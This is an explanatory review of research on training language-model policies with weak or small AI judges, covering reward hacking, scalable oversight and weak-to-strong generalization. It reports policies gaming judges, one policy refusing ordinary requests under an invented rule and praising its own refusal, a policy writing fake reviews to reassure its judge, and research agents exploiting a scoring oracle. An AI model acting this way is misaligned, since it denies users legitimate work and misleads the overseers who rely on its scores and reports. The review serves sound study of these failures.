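| Policy parameters | Peak step with reasoning judge | Answer-only judge's lead in peak rating | 95% interval |
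|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Near the end | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | Near the end | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | About 320 | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 8 billion | About 130 | 302 | 158 to 573 |

With the reasoning judge, larger policies peaked earlier, possibly because more capable policies find a judge's errors sooner. Raychev and colleagues mention this explanation but don't claim to have established it. Each row compares one run per judge, and the intervals cover only uncertainty in the evaluator's comparisons, so another training run could give a different result.

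In a separate set of ratings, the gold rating of the 4-billion-parameter policy trained by the reasoning judge fell from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, while its rating from the judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The two scales aren't comparable, but a falling gold rating alongside a rising judge rating is the usual sign of reward hacking. The ratings also fluctuate a lot. In a neighbouring run, the gold rating rose from 414 to 542 in ten steps.

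The answer-only judge's success with the largest policy is harder to interpret, because that policy peaked at step 450, almost at the end of the recorded run. A longer run might have shown a decline, but there was no sign that the answer-only signal was becoming less useful. In a separate test with an answer-only judge, loosening the restraint that kept the policy close to its starting point generally raised the policy's gold rating.

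### Small judges with a large teacher

The small judges had learned from the labels of the 32-billion-parameter evaluator, which had four times as many parameters as the largest policy. Training therefore passed some of a stronger model's preferences to the policies through a smaller judge. A developer whose only available judge is an older, weaker model would not have such labels.

When both policy and judge had 4 billion parameters, training the answer-only judge on the evaluator's labels raised the policy's peak rating from 476 to 961, and training the reasoning judge on them raised it from 542 to 803. These comparisons probably overstate the gain in quality, because the same evaluator labelled the judges' training data and rated the final stories. A judge that had learned the evaluator's quirks would train the policy to write stories that the evaluator rated highly, whether or not people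 liked them.

The stories themselves give some reason for concern. At the peak of the run with 4-billion-parameter models and an answer-only judge, 94% of the policy's stories opened with the same line. Raychev and colleagues had a different, 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from policies trained by the two kinds of judge. It chose the story from the answer-only judge's policy in 42 pairs, which is too close to half to confirm the advantage. No people rated the stories.

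The widest size gap in the study was between a 4-billion-parameter policy and a 0.6-billion-parameter judge, a factor of nearly seven. The answer-only judge's lead there was only 41 points, with an interval that included zero. The researchers didn't test the judges as writers, so the difference in ability at the task itself is unknown. Their results support using a small judge that has learned from a much stronger evaluator, but provide little evidence about using a weak judge without one.

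### Why a more accurate judge can be a worse trainer

The reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size when choosing between human-written stories. Yet the answer-only judges trained policies to a higher peak in seven of eight comparisons, and in five of those seven the interval for the difference excluded zero. The two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself was harmful. The gold evaluator was also an answer-only model, which may have favoured judges of the same kind.

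Comparing versions of one judge avoids those problems. The researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its own training and used each version to train a policy. The version saved after 250 steps trained a better policy than the one saved after 300 steps, even though it matched the gold evaluator's labels less often (79.2% versus 82.3% of the time).

One reason is the same drift that makes reward models stale. The accuracy test used a fixed set of human-written stories, while training used the policy's latest stories.

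The kind of mistake also matters, as Raychev and colleagues show with the DPO loss. Let $\Delta$ be how far training has shifted the policy towards the better story in a pair and away from the worse one, compared with the fixed reference model. The losses for a correct and a wrong label are

$$\ell_{\text{right}}=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta),\qquad \ell_{\text{wrong}}=-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The difference between their gradients is

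$$\nabla\ell_{\text{wrong}}-\nabla\ell_{\text{right}}=\beta\,\nabla\Delta$$

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so each wrong label adds a push of $\beta\nabla\Delta$ away from the better story. The size and direction of the push depend on the pair of stories.

Suppose two judges each mislabel 20 pairs in 100. The first makes scattered mistakes, which push the policy in unrelated directions and largely cancel out. The second always errs in favour of melodramatic endings, so its mistakes add up and the policy soon writes melodramatic endings everywhere. The second judge is a much worse trainer, even though the two are equally accurate.

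Discarding pairs adds another difference, because two equally accurate judges may contradict themselves on different pairs, so the policy would learn from different stories. Raychev and colleagues offer these points as possible explanations, but they didn't record enough about individual pairs to measure how much each one contributed.

A judge's mistake also does no harm if the policy never produces the answers that trigger it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* describes a judge deliberately built to accept any answer written without the usual box. One policy began exploiting this flaw at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. Another, which didn't start with the habit of leaving answers unboxed, produced only five such answers in 76,800 attempts and never exploited the flaw.

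Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found even larger differences between judges with similar test scores. Their judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained on scores from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which also served as the gold evaluator. The policies had 4 to 8 billion parameters and answered general requests. In the table, an agreement score of 100 means a perfect match with gpt-oss-120b.

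| Judge | Agreement | Result under the gold evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning, given written criteria | 89.72 | Reward hacking |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned by reinforcement alone | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
| 4 billion, reasoning first copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.94 | Score kept rising |

In Liu and colleagues' study, every judge without reasoning eventually led to reward hacking, though larger judges delayed it. Raychev and colleagues succeeded with answer-only judges in their creative-writing study, which seems to conflict with this result, but Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps and used a different algorithm. The two studies agree better on reasoning judges. Those in the creative-writing study were trained with reinforcement learning alone, a method that also failed for Liu and colleagues.

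Even the rising score in the last row was misleading. Liu and colleagues read the answers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and found that it refused ordinary requests, invented a rule prohibiting them and then praised its own refusal. Gpt-oss-120b scored these answers highly, and rewriting its instructions to target the trick didn't help. In a public creative-writing test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 preferred the same policy's answers to those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The small policy had learned to fool much larger models that had never directly supplied its reward. A rising score from a gold evaluator is therefore weak evidence of quality unless someone also reads the answers. The same is true of the story ratings.

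### Other training runs with small or unreliable judges

A small judge doesn't always train a worse policy than a larger one. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a rubric, a list of specific criteria for each answer, to train a policy on science questions. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge raised the policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643, while an 8-billion-parameter judge raised it to 0.594. The smaller judge was a probe, which reads a score from a model's internal activity, and the larger one wrote out its verdicts. How a developer extracts a judgment can evidently matter more than whether the judge is several times larger.

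Reward hacking can also occur when the judge starts out exactly as capable as the model it trains. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Qwen3 models judged their own answers to school maths problems. After one round of training, the original 8-billion-parameter model accepted 93% of the trained version's wrong answers, up from 44%, though the number of wrong answers barely changed. With the same algorithm and data, rewarding exact matches with the answer key instead improved accuracy by three percentage points, so the flaw was in the judge's reward.

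In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared an inaccurate judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with a more accurate one, gpt-oss-120b, on medical and scientific questions. Each judged a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy. Three leading models that took no part in training checked the judges' decisions.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward rose sharply but the three models' scores soon levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit. On medical questions, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Many of GPT-4o-mini's errors were simple. For example, it often gave credit when an answer mentioned only one of the two things a criterion required.

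The answers also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical test. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable judges, notes that even with gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, models judging without the rubric preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The rubric rewarded completeness, and the gains came with declines in accuracy and concision.

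GPT-4o-mini was weaker than the three leading models, but the researchers didn't compare it with the policy. It may well have had more medical knowledge than the 7-billion-parameter policy, in which case the policy had not outgrown it. They did repeat the medical experiment with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the share of wrongly credited criteria started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, much as it had with the smallest policy.

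## Does the judge's own weakness matter more, or its distance from the policy?

Mahmoud and colleagues kept the same inaccurate judge while making the policy more than four times larger. The larger policies gave better medical answers, according to the three leading models that checked the judge's decisions, yet the share of undeserved credit rose by about the same amount in every run. This fits poorly with a natural explanation of reward hacking, that the judge fails because the policy has outgrown it.

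On the gap account, hacking depends on the capability gap between the judge and the policy, so a better policy makes an unchanged judge fail sooner. Kenton and colleagues take this view when they describe hacking as worse with a judge weaker than the policy, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models the success of oversight as a function of the gap. On the judge account, hacking depends on the judge's own errors. The judge accepts some kinds of wrong answer before training starts, and reinforcement learning makes those answers common however capable the policy is.

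Suppose a developer has used an old model to judge one generation of policies and now wants it to judge a much stronger one. If the gap account is right, the same judge will fail earlier than last time, and the developer could delay the failure by moving to the stronger policy in smaller steps. If the judge account is right, the new run should go about as well as the last one, and only a more accurate judge would help much. Such a judge would be worth developing even when the current one is well ahead of the policy.

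Most experiments can't separate the effect of the judge's own weakness from the effect of its distance from the policy. Kenton and colleagues found that the policy exploited a weakened judge faster, but weakening a judge gives it more errors and also puts it further behind the policy. Changing the policy while keeping the same judge has a different problem, because the new policy may also learn at a different speed and write different wrong answers. A crossed design, which trains several policies against several judges, can include two pairings for which these explanations predict opposite results, because one has the more accurate judge and the other has the judge with the larger lead over its policy.

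### Twelve pairings on school mathematics

Wang ran such an experiment on GSM8K, a standard set of school maths word problems. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After training briefly to imitate worked solutions, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems, respectively.

Both policies trained against four judges: Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 3 billion. The smaller policy also trained against a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and two OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion. The larger policy also trained against the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. That makes 12 pairings of policy and judge, each with two to four runs.

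The judge received the problem and the solution but not the answer key. It had to answer, without reasoning first, whether the final answer was correct, and the reward rose with its preference for "Yes" over "No". Training used GRPO without a KL penalty for 150 to 250 steps.

Every judge accepted some wrong answers at the start, so Wang measures how much of the remaining room for error the policy used up:

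$$h=\frac{\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FPR}_0}{1-\mathrm{FPR}_0}$$

Here $\mathrm{FPR}$ is the judge's current false positive rate and $\mathrm{FPR}_0$ is its rate before training. If $h$ is 0, the judge is no worse than it was before training, and if $h$ is 1, it accepts every wrong answer. For example, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at first and about 86% later, which gives $h=(0.86-0.265)/0.735\approx0.81$. The depth of hacking is the average of $h$ over steps 101 to 150. The onset is the first step at which $h$ reaches a threshold and stays at or above it for two consecutive five-step windows.

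The wrong answers that the judges accepted mostly contained ordinary mistakes. Wang examined 220 answers that the judges had accepted and the automatic check had marked wrong. In 127 the plan was wrong, 54 contained an arithmetic slip, and 28 misread a quantity. One answer with an arithmetic slip added up Randy's, Peter's and Quincy's pictures and got 31 instead of 41. Such slips were about as common under the largest Qwen judge (9 of 40 answers) as under the smallest (10 of 40). The policy also didn't get wrong answers accepted by writing at length, since with most judges the accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones.

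### Higher acceptance without better mathematics

No pairing raised mean held-out accuracy by more than 0.04 at any point. The table shows the eight pairings in which both policies had the same judges. The average onsets account for runs that ended before reaching the threshold.

| Judge | Policy | AUC before training | Onset, $h\ge0.3$ | Onset, $h\ge0.5$ | Depth | Accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
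| Qwen 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 14 | 19 | 0.98 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 17 | 21 | 0.97 | 0.61 → 0.43 |
| Llama 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 19 | 39 | 0.83 | 0.33 → 0.11 |
| Llama 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 34 | 46 | 0.80 | 0.61 → 0.44 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 17 | 26 | 0.82 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
| Qwen 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 23 | 37 | 0.65 | 0.61 → 0.59 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 49 | 192 | 0.37 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
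| Qwen 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 45 | 90 | 0.41 | 0.61 → 0.61 |

The accuracy figures in the last column come from greedy decoding, in which the policy always picks its most probable next word. During training the policy samples its words at random instead, and the accuracy of those samples rose in 11 of the 12 pairings. Most of that rise probably didn't reflect learning. For the larger policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, sampled accuracy rose by 23 percentage points in 50 steps, while greedy accuracy rose by 3.5 points, too little to distinguish from no change. The policy had mainly come to give its most common answer more consistently. Wang found the same pattern in all four of the rising cases checked.

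To test whether the training recipe, rather than the judges, had prevented progress, Wang repeated it with a reward based on the known answers. The larger policy's greedy accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges' rewards explain its earlier lack of progress. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval that included zero, so it may have been unable to learn much from any reward in 150 steps.

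In the DeepMind experiment, the judge's reward first improved the policy and later made it worse. Wang's judges were useful for almost none of the training, so Wang's experiment tests how fast and how far errors spread, but not how long a weak judge remains helpful.

### How deep and how fast

Across the 12 pairings, the depth of hacking correlated at −0.69 with the judge's AUC before training (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones tended to accept fewer of the policy's new mistakes. Depth correlated at −0.30 with the capability gap, but the interval included zero.

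Within each family the larger judge held up better, but judges of similar size differed widely between families. With the smaller policy, the depth for judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2.

To test the speed of hacking, Wang chose two comparisons before running any training against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. They rely on a measure of the judge's lead over the policy:

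$$\text{lead}=\log\frac{\mathrm{AUC}}{1-\mathrm{AUC}}-\log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

where $a$ is the policy's accuracy before training. The 3-billion-parameter judge had a lead of 2.40 over the smaller policy. The 7-billion-parameter judge was more accurate, but it faced a better policy, so its lead was only 1.49. On the gap account, the 3-billion-parameter judge should have lasted at least as long as the other. Instead, the policy pushed $h$ to 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner, after 26 steps against 90. The second comparison went the same way, with 19 steps for the pairing with the larger lead and 37 for the other.

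The 0.5 threshold exaggerates the first result because it is just above the level where the 7-billion-parameter judge's errors stopped growing. Wang later applied a threshold of 0.3 to these comparisons, which gave a ratio of 2.6.

The table supports the same reading without any measure of the lead. For the smaller policy, replacing the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 7-billion one delayed the onset at the 0.3 threshold from step 17 to step 49. Under the 7-billion judge, replacing the smaller policy with the larger one moved the onset only from step 49 to step 45. Under the other three judges, the larger policy took longer than the smaller one to reach the threshold.

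One result favours the gap account. At the threshold of 0.5, the larger policy exploited the 7-billion-parameter judge in less than half the time the smaller one needed. Under the decision rule Wang wrote in advance, this counted as an effect of the policy. Wang sets that verdict aside because the difference nearly disappears at 0.3. The choice is reasonable, since three of the smaller policy's four runs ended without reaching 0.5, but it departs from the planned analysis.

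### How much weight the experiment can bear

Wang's measure of the lead is the judge's AUC on a different scale, minus a constant for each policy. With only two policies, the lead and the AUC rank the pairings similarly, and 12 pairings are too few to separate the two measures statistically. Depth and onset both appear to correlate more strongly with the AUC than with the lead, but the 95% intervals for the differences reach zero. Those intervals are also too narrow, because they treat the pairings as independent when several share a judge or a policy.

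The more serious limit is that all but one of these judges were at least as large as the policy, while the gap account matters most when the judge has fallen behind. The exception, the Qwen3 judge, had 0.6 billion parameters to the policy's 1.5 billion, but it was barely weaker at the task, solving 58.5% of the problems to the policy's 61%. It reached the 0.3 threshold at step 18, and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge reached it at step 17 with the same policy. This shows no sign of a gap effect, but both judges ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer, which left little room for the smaller one to do worse. The two judges also came from different model families. Wang had stated before the runs that this pairing couldn't decide the question.

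The experiment also used small models, one dataset and judges that gave their verdicts without reasoning. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* cites earlier work in which more capable models had a larger gap between the reward they received and the one their designers intended. Wang acknowledges that in some of that work the gap grew suddenly at a certain level of capability, and that testing two policy sizes can't rule out such a threshold.

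The paper is a preprint by a single author, Wang. According to its disclosure, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, computed the statistics and drafted the text, while Wang designed the study and checked the results. Another group should repeat the central comparisons, preferably with a judge that solves far fewer problems than the policy.

### The older evidence on reward models

An older experiment, on reward models instead of prompted judges, also found that the evaluator mattered more than the policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to measure how far a policy could optimise against an imperfect reward before true quality fell. Enough human labels would have cost too much, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90,000 of the pairs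 to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised GPT-3 policies against these smaller models.

They tried two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy unchanged, draws $n$ answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. They measured how far each method had moved from the initial policy by $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence between the initial and the optimised policy. The gold score, set to 0 at the start, followed these curves:

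$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

In both curves, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets the later loss, but their values differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n curve based on data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then found it predicted results with up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve probably fails very close to $d=0$, where its slope becomes infinite.

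Setting the slope of the second curve to zero shows when training should stop:

$$\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0\;\Rightarrow\; d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d^*)=\beta d^*$$

Beyond $d^*$ the gold score declines, and at $e\approx2.7$ times that distance the gain is gone. With reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. A small change in $\beta$ can have a large effect. In an invented example with $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a distance of 4.5 to 10.3 and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1. A better evaluator therefore lets the policy move further before the gold score declines, and reach a higher score.

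Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different kinds of error. If the reward equals true quality plus independent random noise of equal variance, selecting answers with high rewards selects equally for quality and noise, so half of the apparent gain is real. The gold score then grows more slowly than the reward but never falls. They expect the fall, which $\beta$ represents, to come mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model might have learned that longer answers are better, which was true in its training data, and continue to reward length when it no longer improves the answer.

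Gao and colleagues also tested the effect of policy size, using policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and a reward model with 12 million. The larger policy gained less because it started from a higher gold score. But both policies peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same difference between the reward and the gold score. A comparison using a 3-billion-parameter reward model gave similar results. They had expected the larger policy to over-optimise substantially faster.

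This reward model was 100 times smaller than one policy and 500 times smaller than the other, a much wider range than Wang's. Still, it had learned from a 6-billion-parameter model's labels, so its position was unlike that of an old model judging a new one from its own understanding. Gao and colleagues call their look at policy size brief and note that two sizes could miss a trend. (Wang's preprint adds that the finding contradicted other internal results at OpenAI, but Gao and colleagues attach that caveat to a finding about the amount of training data.)

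Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may no longer hold once policies can actively manipulate the evaluator, which they thought their models were too weak to do. The imaginary reviews that the DeepMind policy wrote to reassure its judge look closer to manipulation than anything in their paper.

The curves have held up fairly well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model, although a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well. The effect of preference data size is less settled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data without finding a clear law.

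The formula also gives an estimate of what a developer gains by refreshing the reward model. If training covers the same total distance in $k$ equal stages, with a reward model trained on new labels at each stage, the predicted gold score is

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

Refreshing the reward model gives a benefit of $\beta d\log k$, assuming that the coefficients stay constant and the distances add. In RLAIF, though, the new labels would come from the same judge, so refreshing would keep the reward model consistent with the judge's labels but couldn't correct the judge's errors.

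### How a better policy can make the same judge worse

The best support for the gap account comes from Raychev and colleagues' creative-writing study. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, larger policies peaked earlier and then declined, though the largest of the four sizes tested also reached the highest peak. But with an answer-only judge of the same size, larger policies did better and did not decline earlier.

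Which errors a policy exploits depends on both models. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* multiplies the rate at which the policy makes a given mistake by the rate at which the judge accepts it, and finds that the product predicts the first flaw a policy will exploit better than either rate alone. For example, a judge might accept one kind of wrong answer 90% of the time and another kind only 30% of the time. If the policy writes the first kind once in 10,000 attempts and the second once in 100, then over 10,000 attempts the first would be rewarded about once and the second about 30 times, so training will probably strengthen the second kind sooner. A policy with different error rates could exploit different flaws in the same judge.

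Wang's figures also show that a judge's accuracy depends on the policy it is judging. All four judges tested on both policies had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that judges reject fewer of a stronger model's mistakes. This makes the two accounts harder to separate, because even if only the judge's errors matter, a stronger policy can increase them by writing answers that are harder to judge. A judge's record with the previous model is therefore weak evidence that it will do as well with the next one.

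The most accurate of the four judges, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, lost only 0.012 in AUC. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 0.036, and the two least accurate judges each lost more than 0.06. Four judges are too few to establish a pattern, but judges that start out more accurate may lose less accuracy as the policy improves.

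## Can a strong model learn more than its weak teacher knows?

In the experiments so far, the policy could exploit the judge's mistakes, but mistakes in training labels don't always do that much damage. A strong model that learns from a weak model's labels often becomes more accurate than the weak model, an effect known as weak-to-strong generalization. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) introduced the term in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They used a small model in place of human supervisors to study how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

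The strong model has already learned a great deal from predicting text. It may be able to tell a favourable film review from an unfavourable one before anyone trains it to. The weak teacher's labels then only have to indicate which task to do, and they can do that even if many of them are wrong.

Evidence that a strong model can learn more than its weak teacher knows seems promising for RLAIF with a weak judge, but most of it comes from models trained on a fixed set of labels. In reinforcement learning, the policy can keep searching for answers that the judge scores highly.

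### Measuring what the student recovers

The standard experiment has three steps. The researchers fine-tune a small model, the teacher, on correct labels for a task, and have it label new examples. They then fine-tune a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to estimate the best it could do. The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three results:

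$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

In one test by Burns and colleagues, the teacher was AlexNet, an old image-recognition network that identified 56.6% of images correctly. A newer network reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, so it recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 percentage points, a PGR of about 0.42. A less capable student reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with correct ones, a PGR of about 0.58. The second student had the higher PGR even though it was less accurate. PGR can't rank students by accuracy because it measures the share of a gap recovered, and the size of that gap differs from pair to pair.

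### Language tasks and chess

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family that had only learned to predict text. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. These models are several generations old, but later studies still use the same experimental design.

The first set of tasks was 22 language benchmarks on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted to questions with two possible answers. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. With the same teacher, larger students recovered more of the gap.

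In chess, where the task was to predict the best move in a puzzle, larger students instead recovered a smaller share of the performance gap (PGR) from the same teacher. PGR was over 40% when the student and teacher were close in size, and close to zero with the smallest teachers.

Burns and colleagues also tested whether a chain of models could bridge a wide gap between teacher and student. A small model taught a slightly larger one, which then labelled examples for the next. There were two intermediate sizes before the final student. This resembles a developer using each generation of models to supervise the next. The chain clearly helped in chess, especially for the largest students. In preliminary tests, it helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on predicting human preferences. The researchers suspect that a chain helps only on tasks where a wider gap worsens results.

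Another method worked better on the language tasks. It added a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answer, even when the teacher disagreed. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, the method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

### Predicting human preferences

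The third type of task is the closest to RLAIF because the student learned to predict which of several ChatGPT replies people preferred, as a reward model does. It usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when teacher and student were fairly close in size.

Burns and colleagues suggest that the models may represent this task less clearly than the others. To test this, they first trained the student further to predict the text of ChatGPT conversations, without the human ratings. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, measured against a ceiling that had the same extra training.

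When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Stopping at peak accuracy would have added about five percentage points to performance gap recovered (PGR), but finding the peak required the correct labels.

The experiment did not use these reward models to train a policy. It therefore tests whether a strong model can become a better judge than its teacher, but not whether that judge would stay reliable during reinforcement learning.

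### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer, although they should have been better at fitting any pattern in the labels. One possible reason is that a small model's mistakes form no regular pattern for a large model to learn.

Irregular mistakes are fairly harmless when there is enough data. Suppose a teacher labels 11 very similar examples, getting each right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. There is about a 92% chance that most of the labels are right, so a student that learns what the examples have in common can be much more accurate than any single label. If the teacher makes the same mistake on all 11, averaging can't correct it.

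Burns and colleagues compared these cases by building sets of labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of error. With random errors, a simple student trained on a large model's internal features became far more accurate than its labels. When the teacher used a subset of the same features, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly, the student hardly improved on it. In a more extreme test, the researchers added the teacher's answer to the end of every prompt, so the student could match the labels by repeating it. Average PGR fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 on the original tasks.

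A future model might be in much the same position even if nobody adds the verdict. Models trained on large amounts of human writing may get very good at predicting what a person would say, and could learn to say that instead of what they know. The student may have less practice at predicting a small model than at predicting people, so the results with small teachers could be too optimistic.

Mathematical studies of simpler models support the distinction. In linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs, *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that a student can filter out much of a teacher's random variation, but the teacher's blind spots limit what the student learns. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) constructs two cases in which the teachers have the same average squared error, 5, and the student's error depends only on whether it can represent its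 teacher's largest errors. The student's error is 6 if it can and 3 if it can't, because it can't copy errors that it can't represent.

Training on more of the weak teacher's labels can make the student worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies linear regression in which teacher and student are the same kind of model. The student beats the teacher only within an intermediate range of label counts, because too few labels give it too little signal and too many let it learn the teacher's noise. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) finds a similar limit on training time in small image-style networks. With plenty of data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but training for too long can undo some of the gain.

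The improvement can be large under favourable conditions. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) describes a setting in which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error would cut the student's to a quarter. It also identifies conditions under which the student doesn't improve on the teacher at all. These models are all much simpler than a language model, so the results are more useful for explaining the experiments than for predicting how much a particular student will gain.

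### AI agents look for better methods

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which AI agents tried to raise PGR. The teacher was a Qwen chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen base model with 4 billion. The main task was again to choose the better of two chat replies.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel, running their own experiments and sharing results. After five days, or 800 hours of combined agent time, they had reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

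Several of the agents' methods used the student's own knowledge to decide which labels to trust. One of them, which reached 0.78, treats the teacher's label as unreliable evidence and applies Bayes' rule. If the teacher says that reply A is better, the probability that A really is better becomes

$$P(A\mid \text{“}A\text{”})=\frac{P(\text{“}A\text{”}\mid A)\,P(A)}{P(\text{“}A\text{”}\mid A)\,P(A)+P(\text{“}A\text{”}\mid B)\,P(B)}$$

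Here "A" in quotation marks is the teacher's label, and $P(A)$ is the probability the student gave A before training. Suppose the teacher labels a pair "A", it is right 70% of the time on pairs like this one, whichever reply is better, and the student gives A a probability of 0.2. The corrected probability of A is $0.14/0.38$, or about 0.37, so the corrected label favours B. The student trains on the corrected labels, and the method then uses the student's improved predictions to re-estimate how reliable the teacher is.

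The agents' best method also did well at judging solutions to maths and programming problems, two tasks they had not used to develop it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a PGR of 0.94 for maths and 0.47 for code, the latter about twice the human result. The second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

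A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system was less successful, with a gain of half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective one, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the Bayesian method that scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 has apparently not been tested at that scale.

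Wen and colleagues blame the weak preferences that Sonnet's base model showed between replies. If the student gives A a probability of 0.5, the formula's result of 0.7 depends only on the teacher's label, so the student adds no knowledge that could correct the teacher. The researchers had asked the model to choose immediately between A and B, and they think letting it reason first might have drawn out more of what it knew.

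The score of 0.97 also depended on information that a developer with a weak judge would lack. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked, receive a score based on those labels, and keep whatever raised it. Some found shortcuts, such as ignoring the teacher and always choosing the most common answer to a maths problem. Anthropic disqualified the shortcuts it found. The results on maths and code are better evidence that the best method works, though the researchers still allowed new settings for the agents' methods on each task.

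### A teacher that knows different things

The usual explanation for a strong student outperforming its weak teacher is that the teacher's labels draw out what the student already knows. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that the teacher may also know things the student doesn't. They paired four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each pair on 15 language tasks.

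| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
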